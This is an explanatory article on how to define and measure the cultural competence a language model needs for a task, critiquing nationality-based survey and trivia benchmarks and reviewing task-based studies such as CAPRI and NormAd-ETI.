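# How to specify the cultural competence a language model needs for a task, and how to measure it

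## What cultural competence means in a language model

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a user. Its cultural competence is how well it meets the culture-dependent demands of a task and its users. People in many countries use the same few models for letters, lessons and advice, and a reply that suits one reader can confuse or insult another.

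A model that can name every Korean public holiday may still write an email in Korean that offends the user's boss. Korean verbs carry endings that mark the relationship between speaker and listener, and the wrong ending can make an otherwise correct sentence rude. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), on data for a banking app's customer-service assistant, lists six of these speech levels, four formal and two informal, and notes that two of the formal ones are falling out of use. According to *NormGenesis* (2025), which presents a method for generating dialogues that follow social norms, a polite Korean thank-you to a superior mentions the superior's status as well as their contribution, while an American one usually leaves out rank.

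A model's style can carry over into the emails that workers write from its drafts. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one from a blunt AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted hedges, apologies and polite request forms per 100 words. Compared with their unaided emails, Japanese writers used 3.70 fewer of these markers with the blunt draft, while their count changed by only 0.23 with the apologetic one. The Americans' count changed by 4.90 with the apologetic draft and 0.53 with the blunt one. On average, more than 85% of the words in the AI-assisted emails came from the draft.

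Those figures probably overstate the everyday effect. Sakai and colleagues picked the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast in style and left out people who skipped one or both drafts, who made up more than a third of the Americans. No real supervisor read the emails, so we don't know how one would have reacted.

### Culture and its proxies

Anthropologists have argued over the meaning of "culture" for more than a century. For work on language models, *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) usefully defines it as "the collective ideas, shared language, and social practices" that arise and change as people in a society interact. Ideas include values, norms and everyday knowledge. Language includes dialect and degree of formality. Social practices cover who is talking to whom, in what setting and for what purpose. Writing an email to a boss, for example, involves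 all three.

Researchers can't measure culture in this sense directly, so they measure a stand-in, or proxy. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) read more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined "culture". Instead, the papers defined it implicitly through their choice of test data. Some used demographic proxies, such as country, language, religion or age group. Others used topics on which groups differ, such as food, etiquette or values. Many combined the two, for instance by asking about the festivals of one country. Region and language were the most common demographic proxies. Of 90 papers, Adilazuarda and colleagues counted 37 that used region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both.

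Countries are convenient proxies for culture because they have census figures, opinion surveys and official languages, and researchers can quickly recruit people by nationality. Survey answers are also convenient, because they turn values into numbers that a program can compare. But a proxy always leaves something out. Liu and colleagues point out that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. A question about how "the Chinese" eat it therefore has no single answer. An accountant in Seoul also belongs to a profession, a generation, a family and perhaps a church, and which of these matters depends on the situation.

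### What carries over from people to models

Research on language models takes much of its idea of competence from research on people, particularly the work of Darla Deardorff, a scholar of international education. For a 2004 doctoral study, *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome*, Deardorff asked 23 specialists over three rounds how to define intercultural competence. In the last round, 19 of 20 accepted the definition "the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately in intercultural situations", an ability they based on a person's knowledge, skills and attitudes.

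"Effectively" and "appropriately" set separate conditions. In a talk reported in the University of Illinois' *A lifelong journey, not a destination* (2022), Deardorff explained that effectiveness is about whether the people involved met their goals, and appropriateness is about whether they did so in a fitting way. An email that gets the writer a day off but insults the boss is effective but inappropriate, while a gracious refusal that the boss mistakes for a yes is appropriate but ineffective.

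For people, much of the definition concerns attitudes. Deardorff's specialists included respect, openness and curiosity, and in a recent interview, NAFSA's *Cultivating Connection Across Cultures*, Deardorff said that competence is "more than just skills" and named humility and empathy. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) leaves these parts out for AI systems because it does not assume that a model has motives or attitudes. It keeps what an observer can find in the text: accurate knowledge, skills such as interpreting and comparing practices, and the outcome of effective and appropriate communication. An evaluator can therefore score a model's respectful wording without deciding whether the model feels respect.

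Nineteen of the 20 specialists in Deardorff's study also agreed that assessing competence takes more than observable performance. One plausible explanation is that a person's curiosity and openness give some reason to expect decent conduct in untested situations. An evaluator who sets motives aside can't make that inference. Nejadgholi and colleagues accordingly treat a capability as behaviour in a particular interaction rather than a trait the model carries everywhere, so evaluators have to test the situations they care about.

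Deardorff (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Assessing Intercultural Competence*, counted more than 140 assessment tools, most of them questionnaires in which people rate themselves, and argued that these capture only half of the picture. Appropriateness depends on how other people receive the behaviour, so other people have to judge it. This applies almost unchanged to language models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's email was polite needs to ask someone who might receive it, even if the model has already rated the email itself.

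### Prompts, benchmarks and scores

A prompt is the text a user or tester gives a model. A cultural cue is anything in the prompt that signals the relevant culture, either explicitly ("I work in Seoul") or implicitly, as when the user writes in Korean and uses the boss's title. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a retired teacher from Busan. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models.

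Evaluators also distinguish between intrinsic evaluation, which tests a model's knowledge in isolation, and extrinsic evaluation, which tests what the model produces when it carries out a task. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) applied this older distinction to culture. An intrinsic test question might be "Who heads the government of India?" For their extrinsic test, Bhatt and Diaz had six models of the time explain 345 topics and write children's stories on 35 more, varying only the reader's nationality, with 193 nationalities in all. One prompt read "Explain elections to an Indian person in English." When the topic was legislatures, an answer for an Indian reader described the Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha, the two houses of India's parliament, and an answer for an American described the Senate and the House of Representatives.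 This test is closer to real use than a quiz, but its prompts state the reader's nationality, which a pupil in Mumbai who wants help with civics homework may never do.

Explanations, stories and emails are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers, so evaluators often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights. Suppose a rubric for an email refusing extra work gives three points for a form of address that suits the reader's rank, two for a refusal the reader cannot mistake for consent, and one for offering an alternative. A draft that meets the first and last criteria earns four points out of six. Teachers used rubrics for intercultural skills before anyone applied them to models, and Deardorff warned that a general rubric misses much of the subject unless its criteria match specific learning objectives.

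People can apply a rubric, as can a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers). *CAReDiO* (2025), a study of how to choose training data for cultural alignment, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate answers for cultural awareness from 1 to 5. The questions came from real conversations between models and people in 75 countries. A developer cannot tell from such a score alone what went wrong. *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic metric that identifies, rates and explains the cultural errors in a reply.

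### Generic demographic probes

Many well-known tests of culture in language models are generic demographic probes. They consist of survey, persona or trivia questions that are labeled with a nationality or another group and aren't tied to a task.

Many of the questions come from the World Values Survey, an international academic programme that interviews people about their beliefs. One item asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful. Another asks whether people agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. A tester can put the same items to a model, often with a persona prompt such as "answer as an American", and compare its replies with those of real respondents. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a page in an international catalogue of household surveys, lists 2,596 respondents for the United States, of whom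 1,028 chose trust and 1,559 chose caution. A model whose replies split in about the same way would count as close to American opinion on that item. The survey's interviewers were told to say that no answer was right or wrong, but the test treats the distribution of people's answers as the correct one.

Other probes use the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures by their scores on what are now six dimensions. One, power distance, is how far people accept that power is unequal. A sample question in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) is how often, in the respondent's experience, "subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss", with answers from "never" to "always". UBC Sauder's *Values Survey Module (VSM)* lists a different item under power distance, the importance of having a boss one can respect. Testers convert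 a model's answers into scores on the dimensions and compare these with a country's published scores. However, the official guidance, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*, restricts the questionnaire to comparing matched samples from different societies and tells individuals that their own scores "do not reveal your culture".

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on trivia about customs, much like a school quiz. One question asks what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. Contributors drew ideas from their own daily lives, and an AI helper turned each idea into a question with four options. Five people from the region then checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. The benchmark has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. In the easier version, the model picks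 one option, and blind guessing scores 25%. In the harder version, it must judge each of the four options true or false and get all four right, so blind guessing scores about 6%. The human comparison group scored 92.4%.

Trivia questions can expose gaps in a model's knowledge of a culture, and survey items can show whose stated opinions its answers resemble. Neither test includes a user who wants something done, so a good score doesn't show whether the model can, for example, write a culturally appropriate email to the user's boss.

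### Starting from the task

The alternative is to start with the task, list what culture changes in it, and test those things. For some tasks the list is short. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical reasoning as a task that does not depend on cultural context and hate speech detection as one that does, because norms about offence vary. For an in-car assistant, the list might include local forms of address and the degree of formality that drivers expect. *LoCar* (2026) evaluates such assistants on navigation and questions about the car, and its measures include the handling of Korean speech levels. The drawback is that each new task needs new tests, because a good result for a car assistant is weak evidence of how a model will handle office email, while a single trivia benchmark can rank every model. This may help explain why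 task-based work has been slow to appear. Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) found almost no studies of working applications in particular cultural settings, and Leiter and colleagues (2026) still described benchmarks for culture in free text as scarce.

From task to decision, the work runs in this order:

1. Developers describe the deployment context, meaning the users, language, place, purpose and stakes, and decide which cultural capabilities the task calls for.
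2. They turn those capabilities into cultural requirements. A cultural requirement is a testable statement of what the model must or must not do in a stated situation, such as "when the user writes to a superior, the draft keeps a formal speech level throughout".
3. They choose the reference group, the people whose judgement defines an acceptable answer. For an email to a Korean manager, that could be Korean office workers in similar firms.
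4. They write test cases, which are prompts or whole conversations that put the model in the situations that the requirements describe.
5. They fix a pass mark before seeing any results: a minimum score, or an upper limit on failures.
6. They run the model, and people or a model judge score its answers against a rubric.
7. They compare the scores with the pass mark, check what the law requires, and decide whether to release the system, restrict its use or send it back for more work.

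## Why tests based on nationality and survey answers do not show fitness for a task

Suppose a company in Seoul needs a model for its office email assistant, and one candidate's answers to the World Values Survey are unusually close to those of Korean respondents. That result counts in the candidate's favour only if the closeness comes from the model rather than from how the tester laid out the questions, and if models with closer answers write better emails for Korean offices. Both conditions concern validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Experiments have found problems with each, and solving one would not solve the other. For example, a score that stays the same however the questions are laid out can still be unrelated to the quality of the emails.

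Many well-known tests are open to both problems. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 culture benchmarks and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as a set of facts or surveyed attitudes. They describe faults such as equating countries with cultures, assuming agreement where people disagree, and leaving out a situation's context. They chose the 20 by hand, so their review shows that these faults occur in widely used tests but doesn't measure how common they are.

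### Scores that change with the layout of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the layout of each question. In one comparison they reversed the order of the answer options, and in another they had the model reply either with an option's number alone or with its full text.

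To judge whether the resulting shifts were large, the researchers compared them with differences between people in different countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point answer scale (0.33). Changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than that. The comparison is rough because it sets a difference between averages against a standard deviation, but it suggests that a tester could report that a model leans towards Japan when another layout would have put it nearer Brazil.

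Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in how the five models rated job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o first rewrote the letters in contrasting pairs, for example one individualist and one collectivist in tone, with 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The researchers varied the number of points on the rating scale, the role they gave the model (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), whether it compared two letters or rated each alone, and whether it had to explain itself before rating. Changing the role made a significant difference on three of the six dimensions. Asking for an explanation had an effect of 0.770 on the pairs that contrasted long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on the power-distance pairs, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Rating cover letters is much closer to a real task than answering a questionnaire,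 but the results still changed with the test's setup, so task-based tests need the same stability checks.

Another experiment shows that one design choice can change a test's result. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the model to compare lives from 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint in every comparison, so there was no ranking.

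Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found similar instability when they tested a range of openly available models on 206 World Values Survey questions. They varied the prompt style and the order and type of option labels, for instance using numbers instead of letters. They also compared three ways of determining a model's answer: the probability it gives each option's label, the probability it gives each option's full text, and the text it generates. With all three methods, the answers changed when the format changed. Larger models were more consistent, which is some reason to expect current systems to do better, but testers can only find out by repeating each question in several formats.

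### Users, personas and forecasts

Testers must also decide whether and how to mention a country in the question. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four approaches with newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions across seven languages and 13 countries. The prompts for Kenya, which were in English, either named no country, described the user ("I am from Kenya"), assigned a persona ("Answer as if you are from Kenya") or requested a forecast ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?").

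For each answer they calculated its distance from the spread of real respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted this from the distance of the answer the same model gave in English with no country named. A positive result means that the prompt moved the model closer to the respondents. The averages were:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
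|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude it did as well as the persona. Of the four methods, naming the user's country is the closest to what happens in an email assistant. It had less effect, and it moved Qwen's answers slightly in the wrong direction.

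The prompts are different requests, so a model can reasonably answer them differently, unlike the instability that appears when someone reverses a list of options. A Kenyan who asks a model for its view on immigration may not want the average Kenyan opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is better. The differences are a problem for anyone who publishes a single figure for a model's "alignment with Kenya", because four defensible prompts produce four figures.

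The distances are also hard to interpret in absolute terms because they mix the model's errors with disagreement among the respondents. Each model gave only one answer per question. On the survey's question about trust, for example, Americans split about 40% to 60%, so a model that picks the majority answer is still 0.40 away, and no single answer would do better. GPT-5.4's forecasts reduced its average distance only from 0.343 to 0.270, but part of the remaining distance reflects this disagreement.

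Results also vary a good deal by country and topic, which averages hide. Forecasts improved most on religion, and three of the models did best on Jordan. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen's forecasts moved further from respondents' answers in all three. GPT-5.4 also greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small ones.

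Khan and colleagues found worse results for persona prompts with older models. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Using software to tune the prompt on half of the questions and their human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's respondents were a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to answer as someone from that country. Some of the gap may come from the method, since averages over many people tend to be closer together than single answers are.

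### From survey answers to behaviour

Even within a questionnaire, a few answers predict the rest poorly. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This held for both the published country scores and the scores they calculated from models' answers. As they added dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but part of that rise is automatic because the two groupings then share most of their data. A model may score close to Korea on power distance but far from it on the other five dimensions.

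Shen and colleagues tested whether models' stated values match the actions they favour. For each survey question, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday situations with two possible responses. In one situation, written for the question of how important family is, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the main character either prepares a room or looks for an assisted-living home nearby. The models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' survey answers. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, the survey answers account for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. Two Qwen models reached about 0.4 with one way of reading answers, while some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

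Survey answers may predict the model's judgments poorly partly because of the situations, which language models wrote and checked. Someone who chooses assisted living for a relative may care about family as much as someone who clears out the spare room for them. Rating an action also differs from writing an email. Still, if survey answers barely predict how a model judges a situation written to match the same question, they are unlikely to predict how it words a refusal to a Korean manager.

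### Survey distances and the wording of answers

In 2024, Bhatt and Diaz tested six models on longer writing by having them produce explanations and children's stories for readers of different nationalities. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open ones from the Gemma and Llama families, are now of historical interest. The researchers collected five answers to every prompt, at two randomness settings for every model except GPT-3.5, for a total of about 3.7 million explanations and 370,000 stories.

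They first measured how much the text changed with the nationality, using word edit distance. This is the fewest word additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Turning "The president heads the government" into "The prime minister heads the government" takes one replacement and one addition. The longer sentence has six words, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33.

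A model rarely writes the same thing twice, so Bhatt and Diaz also measured how much the five answers for a single nationality varied. Answers varied more between nationalities than within one for every model and both tasks, so the models were responding to the nationality cue. Stories typically varied more than explanations. The amount of variation among explanations differed widely by topic, probably because some topics, such as elections, depend on the country and others, such as inertia, do not.

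They then picked out the words most characteristic of each nationality. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children featured Raj, temples and peacocks, and those for Nigerian children featured Tunde and Lagos. Its explanations of politics mentioned the Bundestag for German readers and Brexit for British ones. Some words on the lists had no obvious link to the country, and the names in the stories tended to come from the country's ethnic majority.

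Their last question was whether countries with similar values received similar text. They took each country in turn as an anchor and ranked the others in two ways. One ranking used BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, to put the countries with the most similar texts first. The other put the countries with the most similar survey values first, using either Hofstede's six scores for 94 countries or 249 World Values Survey questions for 64 countries. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, it is

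tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and 0 means no relation. Suppose the text ranking for country A is B, D, C and the survey ranking is D, C, B. Only D and C appear in the same order in both rankings. The other two pairs are reversed, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

Bhatt and Diaz plotted their coefficients instead of listing them, and described them all as close to 0. The coefficients were mostly slightly positive with Hofstede's scores and mostly slightly negative with the World Values Survey. Bhatt and Diaz concluded from these results and from the culturally relevant words in the texts that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence do not correlate.

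The data don't support a conclusion that broad. The survey values in the calculation came from people, and the six models never answered the surveys, so the experiment doesn't compare a model's score on a probe with its performance on a task. A very competent model could also produce a tau near 0, because people in two countries can hold similar values while their parliaments, currencies and children's names differ, and an accurate explanation of photosynthesis needn't reflect anyone's attitude to authority. The words in the texts are even evidence that the models used what they knew, at least when the prompt stated the nationality. Nobody checked whether the explanations were correct or whether readers liked them.

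The experiment does support the narrower point that a developer can't use the distance between two countries in a values survey to work out how differently a model should write for them. To find out whether a model leaves its knowledge unused, researchers have to test both the knowledge and the task in the same model.

### Conventions that models know but do not apply

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, did this with a dataset called CAPRI. Its main part covers units of measurement and currency, which suit the purpose because each country usually has official ones. In a typical conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retailer, and later asks what temperature the thermometer in a picture shows. A good answer for this user is in degrees Celsius, rather than the Fahrenheit an American would expect.

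For each conversation, the researchers asked models which country the user came from and what the reading was. They used 3,672 conversations with cues to ten countries and four families of models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL. The best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. With no cues, between 30% and 60% of answers were in the right unit, since a model can guess. That share then rose much more slowly with added cues, even though the prompt asked for an answer that suited the user. When the user said "I am from France", the gap between naming the right country and using the right unit narrowed for every family except Llama.

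When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the stronger ones chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country. Smaller models still lagged behind. So a developer can't judge a model apart from its system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives it), because the same model may fail with one prompt and pass with another.

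CAPRI gives more direct evidence than Bhatt and Diaz's experiment that a model can have the relevant information without acting on it. However, its conversations are all in English, and the scoring covers only units and prices. People who played the chatbot's part also made mistakes, using the right unit in 91.2% of the main conversations and 75.0% of a set of American ones mixed in as a check. Choosing a Korean speech level is harder than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since it depends on the relationship as well as the country. A similar gap between having information and using it seems likely there, but CAPRI doesn't measure it.

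### Training on surveys and training on tasks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that training a model on survey answers transfers poorly to tasks like spotting offensive language. If they are right, survey answers probably don't contain most of the cultural knowledge those tasks need. Their system, CultureManager, searches the web for material about a culture, turns it into training examples in the format of the task, and trains a separate add-on to the model for each culture.

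They compared it with an earlier method that expands World Values Survey answers into a training set of about the same size, around 1,000 examples per culture. The table gives some of their results as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses offensive posts or flags harmless ones. Llama 8B and 70B have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

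| Task and model | Before training | Survey-based training | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic offensive language, Llama 8B | 38.72 | 63.60 | 69.39 |
| Arabic offensive language, Llama 70B | 76.88 | 72.13 | 79.33 |
| Turkish abusive language, Llama 8B | 50.47 | 65.80 | 70.40 |
| Chinese gender bias, Llama 8B | 16.67 | 16.97 | 35.63 |
| Spanish stereotypes, Llama 8B | 46.09 | 57.62 | 51.35 |

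These figures do not fully support the claim of poor transfer. Survey-based training improved the smaller model on eight of the study's ten tasks, and on Arabic offensive language it produced most of the gain that CultureManager did. Some of this improvement may have little to do with culture, because the survey examples train a model to reply with only a number, and the moderation tasks require only a 1 or 0. The larger model, which was already much better at the Arabic task, got slightly worse after survey training.

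CultureManager beat the survey method on eight of the ten tasks, which suggests that material written for a task helps in a way that survey answers don't. But CultureManager also had sample inputs from each task, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from knowledge of the culture and how much from practice with the task. On Arabic offensive language, prompting the untrained model to reason like an anthropologist beat both kinds of training, scoring 76.15 with the smaller model and 81.75 with the larger one.

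### A parallel from tests of gender bias

None of these studies ranks models by a cultural probe and then checks whether the ranking holds for a realistic task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) does this for gender and occupation. It compares three isolated tests of a common type with three realistic tasks. In one test, the model identifies who "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The other two compare the probabilities of male and female words following fragments such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks are writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for learners of English.

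The researchers applied the same three measures to both sides. Suppose the main character is a girl in 80% of a model's stories about nurses and a boy in 20%. The model's distance from an even split is |0.2 − 0.8| = 0.6. Its skew towards males is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Its stereotype score is the share of stories that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They averaged each measure over 40 occupations.

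The study tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The middle-sized Llama model was the least biased of the three on all three isolated tests. The realistic tasks gave nine comparisons, one for each pairing of task and measure, and the middle size was the least biased in two. Choosing a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. The pattern for Flan-PaLM was similar.

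It is uncertain how far this applies to culture. Lum and colleagues studied one kind of bias in models that are now old, and wrote their own prompts instead of collecting them from users. The parallel is closest for survey and persona questions, where a tester also infers a general tendency from short, artificial exchanges. It is weaker for trivia, because a task may depend on a particular fact, and a model that lacks that fact will fail.

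Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model with little bias in its bedtime stories could have more in its reading exercises. If cultural competence also varies by task, replacing a survey with one realistic task won't give a developer a general score either.

### What the probes are good for

The main argument for generic demographic probes is that separate tests for every task are expensive, and most of the expense is in judging the answers. Bhatt and Diaz produced some four million texts with about 45 hours of graphics-processor time on their open models and about $125 on GPT-3.5, but checking whether the explanations were right would have taken experts or verified sources for each country. A survey or multiple-choice quiz comes with an answer key, so a program can mark it for dozens of countries in one run. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who are critical of surveys, grant that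 they allow "scalable comparisons across populations and across models". A developer with users in 40 countries can use such a comparison to decide where to look first.

Probes can also reveal missing knowledge. If a model doesn't know the titles that Korean companies use, it is likely to get them wrong in emails unless the developer supplies them. But passing a probe doesn't show that a model will apply what it knows, since the models in CAPRI could identify a user's country and still answer in the wrong unit. Probes are also useful only if they test facts that the task requires. A model writing to a manager in Seoul doesn't need to know that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues, though that fact may help it write a travel guide.

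For some products, predicting survey answers is the task. A market-research firm might want a first estimate of Jordanian views on religion before it pays for interviews. The probe's questions are then much like those in use, so the results of Wedgwood and colleagues apply almost directly. Based on these results, the firm has reason to ask for a forecast rather than assign a persona, and to trust estimates about religion more than estimates about confidence in institutions. A local model may not do better. Jais, a small model built for Arabic, made forecasts for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco that were on average further from the respondents' answers than its own starting answers were, while all four general models moved closer.

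Khan and colleagues likewise say that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that testers publish their plan before running an evaluation, so that they can't pick the most flattering layout afterwards, and that others then try to overturn the result. With those precautions, the company in Seoul could use a short quiz on Korean workplace customs to drop the weakest models, then have its reviewers read emails written by the rest.

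## Which cultural capabilities a task can call for

The reviewers in Seoul need to agree on what to assess before they read emails from the remaining models. One might check facts about Korean offices, another the tone of the first draft, and a third how the model responds to a correction. All three could call this a test of cultural competence and still rank the models differently.

Nejadgholi and colleagues looked at earlier tests and found that papers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) added another term, "cultural reasoning", in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*. It means that a model recognises a culture's knowledge, values and norms and adjusts its output to what the individual user expects.

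Most tests cover only some of these capabilities. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the capabilities they studied. Only 95 papers, or 0.6%, studied cultural competence directly. All 95 dealt with cultural knowledge, but only 59 with adapting communication. These counts are approximate because language models did the sorting. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on benchmarks for language models, explains content validity as whether a task represents all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A test of cultural competence that covers only knowledge therefore has low content validity. Checking a test's content validity requires a list of the aspects it should cover.

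### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have long had to measure things like democracy, whose meaning people dispute. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, separated arguments about what a concept means from arguments about how to measure it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their framework to generative AI. It has four levels, shown here for politeness in work emails:

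1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. Politeness might include warmth, deference, brevity and not wasting the reader's time.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, together with its indicators. An indicator is an observable behaviour that evaluators take as evidence of something they can't observe directly. For emails to a Korean superior, the indicators might be a formal speech level throughout, the correct title and no blame.
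3. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the scores, including the instructions for raters and the rule for adding up their marks.
4. The measurement is the result, for example that 83 of 100 drafts showed all three behaviours.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. One drawback is that outsiders lose their chance to object. Few office workers can comment on a scoring program, but many could say that a definition of politeness leaves something out. In one of their examples, researchers list the ways a text can demean a group, and people with disabilities point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational".

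Skipping the second level can also produce scores that nobody can interpret. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model reads a story and answers yes, no or neither to whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. The prompt also gives a rule of etiquette in one version, a country and a general value in another, and only a country in the third.

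The correct answer is "neither" for 797 of the stories, which were paired with unrelated rules. For instance, a story about greeting a host and thanking her comes with a rule about dressing neatly. "Neither" is supposed to mean that the rule does not apply, but the prompt doesn't explain this. A single answer therefore covers both whether a rule applies and whether the behaviour follows it. The country-only version leaves out the rule, even though "neither" is correct only because that rule is irrelevant.

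Singh and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Average accuracy fell from 78% when the models were given the rule to 55% when they were given only the country. More than half of that loss came from the "neither" stories, where accuracy fell from 47% to 5%, so the overall drop isn't a good measure of how well the models know national customs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% in the country-only version. It got about 94% of the yes-or-no stories right but none of the "neither" stories, and missing all of those limits a model's score to 70%.

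The researchers then asked the models about the two decisions separately. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' average score for judging behaviour fell from 0.88 when they were given the rule to 0.53 when they were given only the country. Their average for judging whether a rule applied fell from 0.63 to 0.05. If the benchmark's definition had listed the two decisions as separate indicators, someone would probably have noticed that the country-only version can't test the second one.

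Repairs at the third level helped only partly. Adding a definition of "neither" to the original prompt raised accuracy on those stories from 47% to 80% when the rule was visible, but only from 5% to 17% when it wasn't, and accuracy on the other stories fell. Asking separate questions also failed with the five small models in the study. They were much more likely to say that a rule did not apply when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it, although the rule applied equally in both cases. The two larger models did not confuse the decisions this way.

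### Knowledge, framing and adaptation

Nejadgholi and colleagues try to supply the missing second level for culture. They start from three theories about people:

- Milton Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (1986) describes six stages in how people make sense of cultural difference: denial, defence, minimization, acceptance, adaptation and integration. People in the defence stage, for instance, see difference as a threat and their own culture as superior.
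- Christopher Earley and Soon Ang's theory of cultural intelligence (2003) came out of concern about costly failures in foreign postings. Its four parts are motivation, knowledge, behaviour and metacognition, which is monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking.
- Darla Deardorff's process model of intercultural competence (2006) is a cycle. Attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to internal outcomes such as empathy and flexibility, and these lead to effective and appropriate communication.

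Nejadgholi and colleagues consider only what shows in a model's text, so they dropped motivation from the second theory, and attitudes and internal outcomes from the third. They also cite research suggesting that language models have no stable moral stance. Bennett's stages were a harder case because they describe worldviews, but Nejadgholi and colleagues kept them, reasoning that each stage has typical wording. For example, "People everywhere are basically the same" is a sign of denial, and "our way is more advanced" is a sign of defence.

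They grouped what was left into three levels, which they call awareness, sensitivity and competence. More descriptive names are cultural knowledge, framing and adaptation. Knowledge means having the facts, so that the model tells customs apart, doesn't invent any and doesn't lump distinct groups together. Framing concerns the first reply, including whose point of view it presents as normal and whether it ranks cultures. Adaptation concerns whether later replies change when the user reveals something new.

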